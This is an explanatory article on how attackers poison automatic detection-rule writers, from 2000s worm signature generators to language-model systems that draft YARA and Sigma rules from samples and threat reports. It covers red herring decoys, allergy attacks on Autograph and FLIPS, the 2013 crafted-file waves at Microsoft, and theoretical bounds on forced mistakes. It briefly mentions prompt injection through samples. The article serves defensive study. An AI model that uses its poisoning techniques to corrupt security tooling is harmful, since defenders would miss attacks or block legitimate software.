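# How attackers can mislead language models that write detection rules, through planted samples and threat reports

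## What is an automatic rule writer, and where can an attacker reach it?

A detection rule, called a signature in older texts, is a written pattern or query that flags a file, network flow or log event as malicious. Analysts wrote the first rules by hand, and many still do. An automatic rule writer is any system that produces detection rules from examples or descriptions of attacks, whether by counting strings or by prompting a language model. Security firms now use language models to draft rules from a record of what a malware sample did, or from a threat report (a published account of an attack, its tools and its traces).

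Attackers can supply some of the material an automatic rule writer learns from, because malware authors write the malware samples and anyone can publish a threat report. Attackers can therefore design this material to influence the rules written from it. Researchers studied this problem in the 2000s, when the first automatic generators made rules against internet worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network. They found ways to make the generators miss a worm or block legitimate traffic. Language models now take in the same sort of material, but it is unclear how much of the older work applies to them.

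### What a rule looks like

YARA is a common rule format for patterns in files. Here is a YARA rule for Larkmoth, an invented malware family:

```
rule Larkmoth
{
    strings:
        $path  = "/larkmoth/sync/v2"
        $hello = "LMHELLO"
        $label = "Copper Lantern 19"
    condition:
        all of them
}
```

In YARA, the strings section lists the patterns to search for, and the condition is a true-or-false expression about them. A scanner using this rule flags a file only if it contains all three strings. If the last line were `2 of them`, any two would be enough. Sigma rules do a similar job for events in logs. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) describes Sigma as a generic signature format for SIEM systems, the platforms where organisations collect their logs. A Sigma rule might flag every event in which a word processor starts a command shell.

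A rule can flag a harmless item, which is a false positive, or miss a malicious one, which is a false negative. Even a small false positive rate matters, because harmless items vastly outnumber malicious ones. In *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, one rule flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless samples, a false positive rate of 2.3%. On a million harmless files a day, that rule would raise more than 22,000 false alarms. Tightening a rule to reduce false alarms usually makes it miss more attacks. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025), which compared an agent's rules for email threats with rules written by people, found the two about equally fragile and called such rules "by their very nature, somewhat brittle".

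### From worm signatures to language models

In the early 2000s, network operators wrote worm signatures by comparing traffic records and conferring with one another, which took hours or longer. *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) automated this work by gathering traffic from machines caught scanning the network, cutting it into blocks and proposing the most frequent blocks as signatures. A worm that re-encodes itself at every infection leaves no long block to find, so *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) built rules from several short tokens, which are byte strings that a rule can require a file or flow to contain. For one web-server exploit, the longest string common to all the worm's copies also appeared in 92.5% of ordinary traffic, while a rule that required all the common tokens together matched 0.0024% of it. Later tools applied similar methods to malware files. Florian Roth's *How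 to Write Simple but Sound Yara Rules* (Nextron Systems, 2015) describes his generator yarGen, which picks out a sample's unusual strings. *LLMDYara* (Wang and Cheng, 2025), a talk about a language-model rule writer, traces the development of rule generators from yarGen through the byte-pattern tools VxSig and AutoYara. String statistics remain in use alongside language models. *AutoPYara* (2026) presents a new statistical generator, and its sample rule requires all five of its byte strings to be present.

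### The pipeline and its openings

Old and new rule writers follow roughly the same steps. They collect inputs, label them as malicious or harmless, choose features, draft a rule, test it and deploy it. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, pointed out that most learning methods assume their examples come from nature or a helpful teacher, but a rule writer learns from a malicious one. That teacher is the attacker, who has more control at some stages than at others.

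Collection is the stage most open to attackers. Autograph treated an outside machine as a scanner once it had failed to connect to more than a set number of internal addresses, and for the next 24 hours it stored that machine's successful connections as suspicious. An attacker could therefore scan the network and then send whatever traffic they wanted collected. Planting files is even easier. VirusTotal, which scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines, accepts submissions from ordinary users and gives subscribers access to the samples and verdicts (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Weaponizing Ground Truth*).

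Threat reports arrive in much the same way. Google Cloud's documentation for its rule-writing assistant, *Use the Detection Engineering Agent*, says an analyst can paste in a report's raw text or have the model fetch a security blog. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, list open-source detection repositories, blogs and automated malware analysis among the same agent's sources. The network-rule generator in *GenTI* (2026) queries a store built partly from AlienVault OTX and MISP, which organisations use to share traces of attacks. These descriptions show that the channels exist but don't demonstrate an attack through them. The choice of publisher also limits an attacker's access considerably. Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *CTI-REALM*, a Microsoft benchmark for rule-writing agents, used 37 reports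 and detection references from Microsoft, Datadog, Palo Alto Networks and Splunk, where a stranger cannot simply post.

Labelling sorts the collected material into a suspicious pool and a benign pool, which the rule writer treats as examples of malicious and harmless material. This must happen before any rule exists, so the worm systems used a detector that was either too slow to run on all traffic or too crude to trust alone. Port scan detection is one of the crude methods, since it puts even harmless flows from a scanning machine in the suspicious pool. Attackers can also interfere with antivirus verdicts. Yang and colleagues made small edits to files that flipped the verdicts of antivirus engines in both directions, and machine-learning detectors trained on those verdicts then misjudged the original, unedited files. The experiment did not involve rule writers, so it is an inference, though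 a small one, that a rule writer would suffer if it took labels from the same services. With a threat report there may be no separate labelling step, because an author who lists a command as the intruder's has already labelled it.

An attacker's access to the benign pool depends on where its contents come from. Polygraph's pool came from live traffic, which outsiders can add to. Newsome and colleagues warned that planted flows resembling the worm could make a good rule look prone to false positives, so the system might discard it. Roth built yarGen's collection of harmless strings from Windows system folders and installed programs such as Microsoft Office and Firefox, where an attacker would have a hard time planting anything.

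Next the rule writer picks the features that will go into the rule. Polygraph's simplest method kept every token that occurred in all the suspicious flows. yarGen discards any string that also occurs in its harmless collection, scores the rest and keeps the top 20. In both cases the attacker writes the candidate features, within limits. Newsome and colleagues looked at more than fifteen software vulnerabilities and found that exploits for nearly all of them must contain certain fixed bytes, such as protocol keywords or an address that the vulnerable program must jump to. A worm's author could choose much of the remaining content freely.

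They contrasted worms with viruses stored as files, which don't need to exploit anything to run, so their authors can vary every byte. Unlike a rule writer for worms, a rule writer for malware files, whether statistical or built on a language model, has no guarantee that some part of the sample is beyond its author's control. It relies instead on strings that the author would find hard to change.

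Drafting turns the chosen features into a working rule. Both of the yarGen rules that Roth printed in 2015 end with "all of them", so a file must contain every listed string to match. A language model chooses both the features and the logic that joins them. In *Trident*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 13,998 rules from reports on the behaviour of 4,307 malware samples. Some systems also give the model older rules to imitate. The one in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) uses the existing Sigma rules closest to the new threat as templates. An outsider who got a bad rule accepted into a public library might therefore influence later rules, though this is an inference. Unlike a string counter, a language model may also treat text inside a sample or report as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

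Roth advised testing a rule by scanning the malware samples and then a large archive of harmless software. *GenTI* applies the same two checks to network rules, which must fire on all known attack samples and not on clean traffic. The first check uses samples that the attacker wrote, so a rule built around the attacker's bait will pass it. Google's agent checks rules against synthetic log events that it generates from the threat it has extracted. If the threat report was false, the events presumably will be too.

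Outsiders have the least influence at deployment, which is also where the old and new systems differ most. Worms spread so fast that Kim and Karp saw human vetting of signatures as a source of delay. Google Cloud's agent, by contrast, does not load its drafts into the customer's system, and someone has to review the text and create each rule by hand. Other steps also take up the reviewer's time. *Agentic detection engineering*, from the security firm mnemonic, explains that every detection also needs a title, a description, a classification and a comparison with the rules already in place.

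### Two goals and four terms

An attacker who interferes with this pipeline wants either a rule that misses the real attack, leaving defenders to believe they have covered it, or a rule that blocks harmless activity. The attacker may want to block harmless activity to disrupt a competitor's software or a hospital's network. Doing so can also lead defenders to distrust the rule writer or switch the rule off.

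In the literature, poisoning means placing crafted material among the inputs from which a rule writer makes rules. Noise injection, introduced in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006), is poisoning that puts fake attacks into the suspicious pool so that the rule writer fails to extract the real attack's fixed parts. A red herring attack adds unnecessary features to real attack samples so that the rule depends on features the attacker can drop at will. An allergy attack, the subject of *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006), causes a rule writer to produce rules that block legitimate activity.

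Better labelling helps more against some of these attacks than others. Noise injection works only if a fake attack is labelled as real, so a detector that confirms each exploit by watching the target program run would keep the fakes out. A sample carrying a red herring would still pass, because it is a real attack. In 2006, Newsome and colleagues misled Polygraph using only correctly labelled samples.

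### Ten samples of Larkmoth

The invented rule above shows how this happens. Suppose a rule writer has ten samples of Larkmoth. Each contains the path the malware must request from its server and the greeting the server needs before it will reply. Each also contains "Copper Lantern 19", a decoy the malware's author planted for the rule writer to find. The program never reads it.

Each of the three strings appears in all ten samples and nowhere in the benign pool. A rule that requires all three and a rule that requires any two both catch every sample and flag nothing harmless, so a test on this material cannot distinguish them. More samples would not help, because the attacker put the decoy in all ten on purpose and could put it in the next hundred. Extra samples remove only coincidental matches. In Polygraph's experiments, rules made from only two copies of a worm missed every other copy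 because the two had fragments in common by chance, and three copies were enough to fix this.

The rules part company on files that the rule writer has not yet seen:

| File | Strings it contains | Rule requiring all three | Rule requiring any two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten samples | path, greeting, decoy | flags | flags |
| A later Larkmoth sample | path, greeting | misses | flags |
| A harmless program | greeting, decoy | passes | flags wrongly |

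In the second row, the red herring attack, the author leaves out the decoy and the strict rule never matches Larkmoth again. The looser rule still matches, but it can block legitimate programs, as the third row shows. Because the author chose the decoy, it could be a phrase copied from a legitimate program, and if that program also contains a string as short as "LMHELLO", the looser rule will block it. Requiring only the path and the greeting would solve both problems, but the rule writer would have to identify which strings Larkmoth needs, and it can't do that from frequency alone.

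Ordinary evasion, by contrast, starts after the rule is written. Suppose the rule writer did find the sound rule, which matches the path and greeting together. Larkmoth's author could still escape it by renaming the path, but would also have to change the server, and would have to update every installed copy or lose it. This kind of evasion usually begins with finding out what the rule is. Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues (2005) note in *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures* that someone who knows a signature can craft an attack around it, which is one reason commercial vendors usually keep their signatures unpublished. Secrecy gives little protection against a red herring, because Larkmoth's author loses nothing by dropping the decoy, whether or not the rule depends on it, and so never needs to see the rule.

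## How were rule writers made to block legitimate activity?

Chung and Mok argued in 2006 that allergy attacks, which trick rule generators into blocking legitimate traffic, were a more pressing problem than worms that change their form. A rule that blocks legitimate traffic does new damage, while a rule that misses an attack leaves the network about as exposed as it was before. Allergy attacks are also easy to carry out. Against many generators, the attacker doesn't need a working worm and can send suspicious-looking traffic containing a string that the victim's ordinary visitors also send.

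### Turning a web request into a blocking rule

Chung and Mok tried to block legitimate requests by misleading Autograph, which writes rules from the traffic of scanning machines. Machines under the attacker's control scan the network, then open normal connections to the victim's web server and send the request that the attacker wants blocked, such as a browser's request for the home page. The request is harmless, but Autograph finds the same pieces of content repeatedly across these connections and turns them into rules. Once those rules are in force, the network's filter drops everyone's requests for the page.

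As a safeguard, an administrator reviewed Autograph's proposed rules during a training period and blacklisted the ones that matched normal traffic. Autograph would then never make a rule from a blacklisted block or any part of one. Chung and Mok assumed the worst case for the attacker, in which the blacklist already held every block of the target request.

The way around the blacklist depends on how Autograph cuts traffic into blocks. Autograph slides a two-byte window along the traffic and computes a number *r*, called a fingerprint, from each pair of bytes. A block ends wherever *r* = *B* (mod *a*), where *B* is a fixed value and *a* is a setting that controls the average block length. The same content is therefore cut in the same places, whereas with cuts at fixed positions, a single inserted byte would shift every later block. Autograph also ignores any cut that would produce a block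 shorter than a set minimum.

Suppose a request is 200 bytes long and the only cut falls after byte 90, so the blacklist holds bytes 1–90 and bytes 91–200. The attacker sends only bytes 81–200. A cut after byte 90 would now leave a block of ten bytes, which is below the 32-byte minimum, so Autograph continues to the end and produces a block of 120 bytes. This block overlaps both blacklisted blocks but lies inside neither, so the blacklist doesn't cover it, and it matches every full request for the page.

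An attacker would not know where Autograph cuts a request into blocks, so Chung and Mok used random fragments. In each round, two machines sent the same 30 fragments of a request, repeating each one over 50 connections. Chung and Mok targeted Internet Explorer's requests for three web pages at the University of Texas at Austin, and the blacklist covered those requests and five related ones. They ran ten rounds for each combination of fragment length and Autograph settings. Whenever the fragments were at least as long as the minimum block, eight or more of the ten rounds produced at least one rule, and one rule is enough to block the page.

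Chung and Mok ran the experiment on recorded traffic from the two attacking machines, so the suspicious pool contained no traffic from other scanners. They expected that twenty machines and more repetitions would outweigh such traffic on a real network, but they did not test this. Many of the resulting rules would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer, whatever the page, while leaving other browsers mostly unaffected.

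### Which generators were open to it

Chung and Mok attacked only Autograph in practice. They analyzed eight other systems from the published algorithms, so only the Autograph row in the table below is backed by an experiment.

| Generator | What makes traffic suspicious | What goes into the rule | What the attacker would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autograph | It comes from a scanning machine | Frequent blocks | Scan, then send the target request |
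| Honeycomb | It reaches a decoy machine | The longest string that the collected flows share | Send the target request to many random addresses |
| EarlyBird | The same 40 bytes pass between many different addresses | Those 40 bytes | Send the request to about 30 addresses, apparently from 30 others |
| A 2005 generator based on program structure | Similar program code passes between many addresses | The structure of that code | Send pieces of a legitimate program, such as a security patch |
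| TaintCheck | A program is about to use outside data unsafely, for instance as the address of its next instruction | Three bytes of that address | Launch a real exploit that puts three bytes of the target request there |
| FLIPS | A request has unusual bytes, and the server then detects an exploit | The stored request most similar to the exploit's code | Launch a real exploit with the target request inside it |
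| Vigilante | A program is about to run or obey injected data | The conditions an input must meet to cause this | Chung and Mok found no attack |

The remaining two schemes looked for packets with unusual byte frequencies. One then searched for a similar packet leaving the network, and the other compared suspicious packets between sites. Chung and Mok described an attack on each.

They traced the weakness to what they called semantic-free generation, in which the rule writer never determines what a string does in the attack. Vigilante, by contrast, replays the attack in an isolated environment, records how the input took control of the program and derives the conditions that any input would have to meet to do the same. A request for a home page doesn't meet those conditions, so a rule based on them can't block it.

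The detectors in TaintCheck and FLIPS confirm a real exploit before any rule exists. Chung and Mok's attack on FLIPS shows why such accurate detection doesn't keep harmless strings out of the rules.

FLIPS keeps a store of odd-looking requests. When the server catches an exploit, FLIPS takes the first kilobyte of the code the exploit tried to run and searches the store for the closest match. It scores similarity as 2*C*/(*S*₁ + *S*₂), where *C* is the length of the longest shared string and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the lengths of the two texts. The attacker sends a harmless 475-byte request with 100 bytes of rare characters added to the end, which makes it odd enough for FLIPS to store. At the same moment, the attacker sends a real exploit with those 575 bytes in place of its hostile code.

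The server catches the exploit. The harmless request now scores 2 × 575 / (575 + 1,000) = 0.73 against the captured kilobyte. The exploit's request is about 1,050 bytes long and scores only about 0.56 by the same formula, so FLIPS makes its rule from the harmless request. When an ordinary visitor later asks for the page, that request scores 2 × 475 / (475 + 575) = 0.90 against the rule, well above the level at which FLIPS blocks traffic. The detector works correctly throughout. However, the attacker needs a real exploit, which Chung and Mok noted makes the attack far more complicated and riskier than scanning a network.

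### Why a benign pool did not stop it

The obvious defence is to test each new rule against a pool of normal traffic and throw out any rule that matches too much of it. In 2006 Chung and Mok objected partly because this could be slow. Polygraph, with five days of web traffic in its benign pool, could take nearly ten minutes to produce rules from a fairly small suspicious pool, which is a long time when a worm is spreading fast. That objection is weaker now, and by 2015 Roth's yarGen was checking every candidate string against a stored collection of harmless ones.

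Their other objection, that a benign pool contains only past traffic, still stands. An attacker can target strings that legitimate users have not sent yet. The EarlyBird paper had already described a hypothetical attack of this kind, by someone who knows that a document is about to come out. The attacker simulates a worm containing phrases unique to the document, and the resulting rule blocks its release.

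Chung and Mok called this a type II allergy attack and pointed out that it needs no inside knowledge, because many future strings are easy to predict. News sites put the date in their web addresses, Amazon's addresses contained book numbers, and Microsoft's security bulletins had numbered addresses. Browsers also send a date when they ask whether a page has changed since they last fetched it. Chung and Mok thought that rules matching the next thirty days' dates might block every page updated in the coming month. Such a rule has no false positives on the day it is tested, however large the benign pool is.

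*Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), by the same two researchers, added a second variant that exploits the test's threshold. A rule writer usually has to tolerate a few matches in its benign pool, because a pool taken from live traffic may already contain some of the worm. The attacker can stay under that limit by getting the rule writer to produce many rules that each match only a small share of normal traffic. Suppose the limit is 1% and a website has 200 sections that each get 0.5% of the requests. A rule against any one section passes the test, but 200 such rules, one per section, block the whole site. Measuring the rules' combined effect would expose this variant, but not attacks that use strings missing from the pool.

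They tested the attacks on Polygraph and on Hamsa, a faster generator from 2006 that also builds its rules from tokens. Both check candidate rules against normal traffic. The resulting rules would have blocked between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google. These figures describe what the rules would match, not attacks on the three sites, and come partly from a measure of damage based on PageRank, Google's method of ranking pages by the links to them. One of Polygraph's methods scored each token by how much more often it occurred in the suspicious pool than in the benign pool. This method was also vulnerable to the correlated outlier attack, in which real worm samples carry tokens from ordinary traffic.

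### Crafted files in the antivirus industry

The research on worm generators took place in laboratories or on paper. Evidence from working systems came later, from antivirus companies that had automated much of their rule writing to keep up with the volume of malware. In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) reported that Microsoft was receiving thousands of crafted files and suspect reports every month.

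Microsoft collected files from customers and from other companies. Its systems analysed each file, partly by looking at what other vendors' products had called it, then classified it and wrote a rule for it, which the industry calls "signing" the file. They could write either a static rule, which identifies particular known content, or a proactive rule, which is meant to catch new variants as well.

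The first wave ran from 6 March to 12 April 2013. Somebody inserted fragments of antivirus companies' existing rules into the resource sections of clean files, the part of a Windows program that stores data such as icons and text. They then uploaded the files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides the sender's identity. Microsoft had seen none of the roughly 300 files in real use. Its automation treated the inserted fragments as a sign of disguised malware and produced a proactive rule from the clean code, which flagged legitimate software. A partner company also had a false positive from a rule it had copied.

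This is very close to what Chung and Mok described in 2006. They said that material for an allergy attack must look suspicious enough to get used and must lead to the rule the attacker wants. In the crafted files, the rule fragments made the files look suspicious, and the clean code led to the rule the attacker wanted.

The second wave began on 29 April and was still going on in October. This time the sender submitted about 2,000 junk files, and Batchelder and Jia assumed that the aim was to find weaknesses in the rules themselves. Some of Microsoft's static rules relied on a CRC, a short checksum intended for catching accidental errors. Different files can have the same CRC, and an attacker can create such files deliberately. One junk file collided with the rule for a trojan called Simda. Another collided with VisualBoyAdvance, a legitimate program that runs Game Boy games, so a rule written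 for the junk file could have flagged VisualBoyAdvance too. Batchelder and Jia recorded an "almost" false positive from a collision like this.

Batchelder and Jia also described what a finished attack would look like, a future stage that they had not yet seen. The attacker would alter real malware so that its checksum matched a victim's clean file, and would add fragments of a trusted vendor's rules to attract attention. The target company would automatically create a signature for the malware, and its customers would lose the clean file.

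### How the files spread, and what Microsoft changed

The crafted files spread because antivirus companies shared samples. Many vendors wrote signatures for them and passed them on, and some also sent them to outside testing laboratories. Two turned up in the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products. According to Andreas Marx of AV-Test, vendors give samples to aggregators, which share them with testers and other vendors. Testers sort through what they receive but ultimately trust the vendors that supplied it. Once a junk file is in a test set, every vendor has a reason to detect it, since missing it could lower the product's score. Batchelder and Jia warned that this inflated the value of the files and encouraged useless detections.

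Microsoft made several changes:

- Its systems now tried to recognise crafted clean files and signed them only with static rules. A rule for the altered file should then leave the original program alone.
- Static rules used by the automation now had to match on SHA-1, a much longer hash that is far harder to forge than a CRC.
- The automation stopped giving a file credit for other vendors' detections.
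- Companies sharing samples had to attest where they came from.
- Microsoft began watching for anomalies in the reports its products sent back, and it set up a working group with other vendors.

Microsoft also looked for signs that anyone had already exploited its products in this way. It searched the previous three months for false positives that might have been tests and found six suspicious events, but nothing conclusive. It also checked for forged reports among those arriving through Tor and found none. About one in 100,000 of its endpoints used Tor, and these appeared four times as infected as ordinary users' machines but sent junk reports at a tenth of the usual rate. So crafted files did produce false detections in working products in 2013, but Microsoft could not show that anyone had used the method against a chosen victim.

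### Kaspersky's experiment and the 2015 allegations

Companies had known for years that some vendors copied each other's verdicts. In 2010 Magnus Kalkuhl, an analyst at the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, described how Kaspersky had tested this. It made 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies were detecting the ten files. Kalkuhl acknowledged that some of those detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, though copying clearly played a part. Krebs on Security (2015) reported, from interviews with the head of Kaspersky's Russian rival Dr.Web, that both firms had experimented with ways to expose vendors that blindly accepted shared intelligence.

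In August 2015 Reuters published a much more serious claim. In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), two former employees said that Kaspersky had run a secret campaign, beginning more than a decade earlier, to make competitors' products treat harmless files as malicious. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said that some customers' machines had deleted or disabled important files as a result. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, they also said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals that he felt were copying his software.

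Ars Technica's *Report claims Kaspersky faked malware to trip up competitors’ products* (2015) describes the former employees' claim that staff reverse-engineered rival products and then built junk files with the same fingerprints as legitimate ones. This method resembles what Microsoft saw in the second wave, but the resemblance doesn't show who was responsible, because Microsoft had presented the technique to the industry two years earlier, and Batchelder and Jia named no culprit.

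Kaspersky Lab denied the story in a statement quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Kaspersky denies faking anti-virus info to thwart rivals* (2015), saying that it had "never conducted any secret campaign" of the kind and that the accusations were "meritless and simply false". Eugene Kaspersky said that his company had itself been a victim of such activity. The 2010 experiment is not evidence for the allegation, because Kaspersky disclosed it and used files that nobody needed, so copying the verdict did not harm users. The alleged campaign would have targeted files that customers' computers relied on.

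### The VirusTotal poisoning case

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a more recent case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had uploaded many samples to a sharing platform within a short time, all with the same strings and compilation time. The researchers concluded that the uploader had turned one file into many variants with a tool that rewrites program code.

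Some of the variants would not run, but vendors still classified them as part of the family. ATLAS treats this as poisoning of the data that machine-learning models use to recognise the ransomware. This case is weaker evidence of an allergy attack than the Microsoft case, because the record describes no legitimate program that was blocked as a result. The uploader's purpose is unknown.

### Copied labels and automatic signing

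Copying makes a label look better supported than it is. Suppose three antivirus engines each wrongly flag one harmless file in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, all three will flag about one harmless file in a million. If two of them copy the first, all three will flag one in a hundred. A rule writer that counts detections gets a count of three in both cases. In Kaspersky's test, the count could reach 15, including Kaspersky's own detection, but any copied detections added no evidence to Kaspersky's original verdict, which Kaspersky knew was false. Microsoft's decision to stop giving credit for other vendors' detections addresses this problem directly, but it also discards real information when those vendors have done their own analysis.

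Copying alone would have produced only wrong labels, but automatic signature generation turned those labels into rules that flagged other files. In the first wave at Microsoft, one part of the file raised suspicion and the system drew the rule from another. Chung and Mok had already listed this separation among the things that make a generator easy to exploit. If the system had required its rule to match the material that raised the alarm, the rule would have described the inserted fragments and would not have flagged the original clean program, which lacked them. This is an inference from the 2013 account, and it applies only to files with inserted fragments. The requirement would not stop a checksum collision, because the clean file and the crafted one have the same checksum.

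## Can any learner avoid being misled by samples its enemy wrote?

The attacks described so far each beat particular generators, so a better design might have resisted them. In 2006 Newsome and colleagues recommended looking for learning methods with a proven limit on the number of mistakes. In *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008), Venkataraman, Blum and Song proved that an attacker can force a minimum number of mistakes on any generator that looks for patterns in the attacker's samples, however sophisticated the algorithm and even if every label is correct. The minimum depends mainly on how many convincing decoys the attacker can make.

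### Tokens the generator can't tell apart

The proof assumes that each attack has a true signature, a set of "critical tokens" that together identify it. The true signature of the Lion worm, for example, is a two-byte string and a three-byte string.

The attacker hides each critical token among spurious features. A critical token's reflecting set contains that token and every other token the generator rates as equally likely to belong in the signature. Suppose the critical tokens are "aaaa" and "bbbb", and the generator cannot distinguish "aaaa" from "cccc" or "bbbb" from "dddd". It then has four possible signatures and no basis for choosing the right one.

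The size of a reflecting set depends on the generator. If a generator checks only that each token is rare in normal traffic, any rare token can be a decoy. A generator that also checks pairs of tokens leaves the attacker fewer decoys to choose from. Venkataraman and colleagues thought attackers could probably find decoys for any generator that relies on traffic statistics, because traffic contains a few very common strings and many rare ones. The decoys don't need exactly the same statistics as the critical token, as long as they lead the generator away from the true signature.

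### How many mistakes an attacker can force

Venkataraman and colleagues used the mistake-bound model, a standard way to analyse learners that improve as they go. In each round, the attacker chooses a sample, the learner predicts whether it is malicious, and the learner then finds out the right answer. The measure is the total number of false alarms and missed attacks on the worst possible sequence of samples. This setup favours the defender, who learns of every missed attack immediately.

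With *n* = 4 critical tokens and reflecting sets of *r* = 16 tokens each, there are 16⁴ = 65,536 possible signatures built from 64 tokens.

To find the first critical token, the learner has to choose among 16. The attacker sends a sample containing eight of those 16, along with every token from the other three sets. The sample is an attack if the critical token is among the eight, and harmless if it isn't. Whichever answer a deterministic learner gives, there is a true signature that makes it wrong. After the mistake eight candidates remain, then four, then two, then one. That makes four mistakes for each critical token and 16 in all, or *n* log₂ *r*. (The logarithm is to base 2 because each mistake halves the candidates.)

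In practice the vulnerability, not the attacker, determines the critical tokens, so a deterministic learner could do well by luck. If the learner randomizes its choices, the attacker cannot predict its answers, but each of the 16 samples still has a 50% chance of fooling it. The attacker can therefore force eight mistakes on average.

No attacker can force the best learner to make more than 16 mistakes. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes a method that lists every signature consistent with the samples so far and predicts by majority vote. Each mistake eliminates at least half the list, so 65,536 candidates are reduced to one after at most 16 mistakes. The list soon becomes too long to manage as *n* and *r* grow. Littlestone's own algorithm, Winnow, instead keeps one weight per token and multiplies or divides weights after a mistake. It makes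 on the order of *n*(log *r* + log *n*) mistakes, which is not much worse than the limit for majority vote.

However, Littlestone pointed out that a bound on the number of mistakes doesn't determine when they will happen. An attacker could spend a year sending samples that the learner already handles correctly, then cause all the remaining mistakes in a day.

### The price of refusing one kind of error

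Because harmless files so vastly outnumber malicious ones, many detection teams will want a rule writer that never raises a false alarm.

Such a learner can flag a sample only if every possible signature would flag it, so at first its rule must require all 64 tokens. The attacker leaves out one decoy, and the attack gets through. The learner then removes that decoy from its rule, and the attacker leaves out another. The attacker can do this with each of the 60 decoys, forcing 60 misses, or *n*(*r* − 1). Polygraph's simplest method, which required every shared token, had the same weakness. Newsome and colleagues calculated that a worm with 400 droppable decoys could evade it until it had collected 400 samples.

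A learner that must never miss an attack does much worse, because it has to flag a sample if even one possible signature matches. The attacker sends harmless flows that contain one token from each reflecting set, and each false alarm rules out only one signature. The attacker can therefore force *r*ⁿ − 1 false alarms, or 65,535.

| Learner | Mistakes an attacker can force | *r* = 16 | *r* = 4 | *r* = 2 |
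|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | *n* log₂ *r* | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Randomized, on average | ½ *n* log₂ *r* | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| No false positives allowed | *n*(*r* − 1) | 60 | 12 | 4 |
| No false negatives allowed | *r*ⁿ − 1 | 65,535 | 255 | 15 |

All the figures are for four critical tokens. The last two rows differ so much because a missed attack proves that every token absent from it is unnecessary, while a false alarm proves only that at least one critical token was missing.

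Tolerating a few errors of one kind greatly reduces the guaranteed number of the other kind. If the learner may raise *t* false alarms, with *t* less than *n*, the guaranteed number of misses drops to (*n* − *t*)(*r* − 1). One false alarm lowers it from 60 to 45, and three lower it to 15, because a false alarm on a sample missing just one token shows that the token was critical, which rules out its 15 decoys. A learner that may miss one attack faces at least 255 false alarms instead of 65,535.

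For teams that tolerate almost no false alarms, the main problem is how the number of misses grows. Doubling the number of tokens in each reflecting set adds only four mistakes for the balanced learner but roughly doubles the strict learner's misses. Decoys take little effort to add, since they can replace padding that an exploit needs anyway. Each miss also lasts until the team notices it and replaces the rule. If that took a day, 60 misses would give the attacker two months.

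### When the bounds weaken

The strict learner in this model also avoids false alarms on harmless flows that only the attacker would send. A real team mostly cares about its own users, so Venkataraman and colleagues considered an easier task, in which the learner has to be right only about attacks and about harmless traffic that regularly appears on the network.

The difficulty then depends on the overlap ratio *d*, the largest fraction of the critical tokens that appear together in normal traffic. If a signature has ten tokens and at most five appear together in normal traffic, *d* is 0.5, so a rule can be wrong about some tokens and still separate attacks from normal traffic.

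The result covers learners that produce linear separators, which are rules, such as "all of them" or "2 of them", that give each token a weight and flag a sample whose total passes a threshold. An attacker can force log₁/d *r* mistakes (the base is 1/*d*) on a deterministic learner and a quarter as many on a randomized one. With *r* = 16, the deterministic bound is two mistakes if *d* is 1/4, four if it is 1/2 and ten if it is 3/4. As *d* approaches (*n* − 1)/*n*, the bound approaches the general one, up to a constant factor.

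Venkataraman and colleagues concluded that pattern extraction may work for exploits whose tokens rarely occur together in normal traffic, provided that few or no samples have wrong labels. Even then, a lower minimum number of mistakes doesn't guarantee that any practical generator achieves it. They also wanted a measure of overlap that an attacker can't manipulate. A benign pool built from live traffic doesn't provide one, because outsiders can add to it.

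More recent theory lets the learner decline to answer. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) studies a setting where most samples come independently from one fixed source, and an attacker inserts an unknown number of others, all correctly labelled. There is no penalty for declining to answer on an inserted sample. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) presents a learner that keeps a running score and predicts only when one of the two possible answers would make the score drop sharply. Every mistake causes such a drop, which limits the total number of mistakes whatever the attacker does.

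This seems hard to apply to malware. All samples of a new family come from its author, so there is no honest source of malicious examples for the attacker to contaminate. When the learner declines to answer, an analyst also has to spend time on the sample.

### Does the theorem cover a language model?

Venkataraman and colleagues did not discuss language models, so applying their result to one is an inference. The proof allows the learner to use any algorithm and produce any kind of rule, not just a list of required tokens, so it covers a language model that only looks for patterns in the attacker's samples. Writing Sigma rules about behaviour instead of YARA rules about strings doesn't avoid the problem, because an attacker can also add unnecessary behaviour.

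The generators of the 2000s judged a token mostly by how often it occurred, while a language model can use what a string means, what the program does with it and what the model learned in training about other malware. A model that read Larkmoth's code might find that nothing uses "Copper Lantern 19" and leave it out of the rule. Such knowledge would shrink the reflecting set. At *r* = 1 in the table, the generator has no decoys left to confuse with the critical tokens, and every bound is zero.

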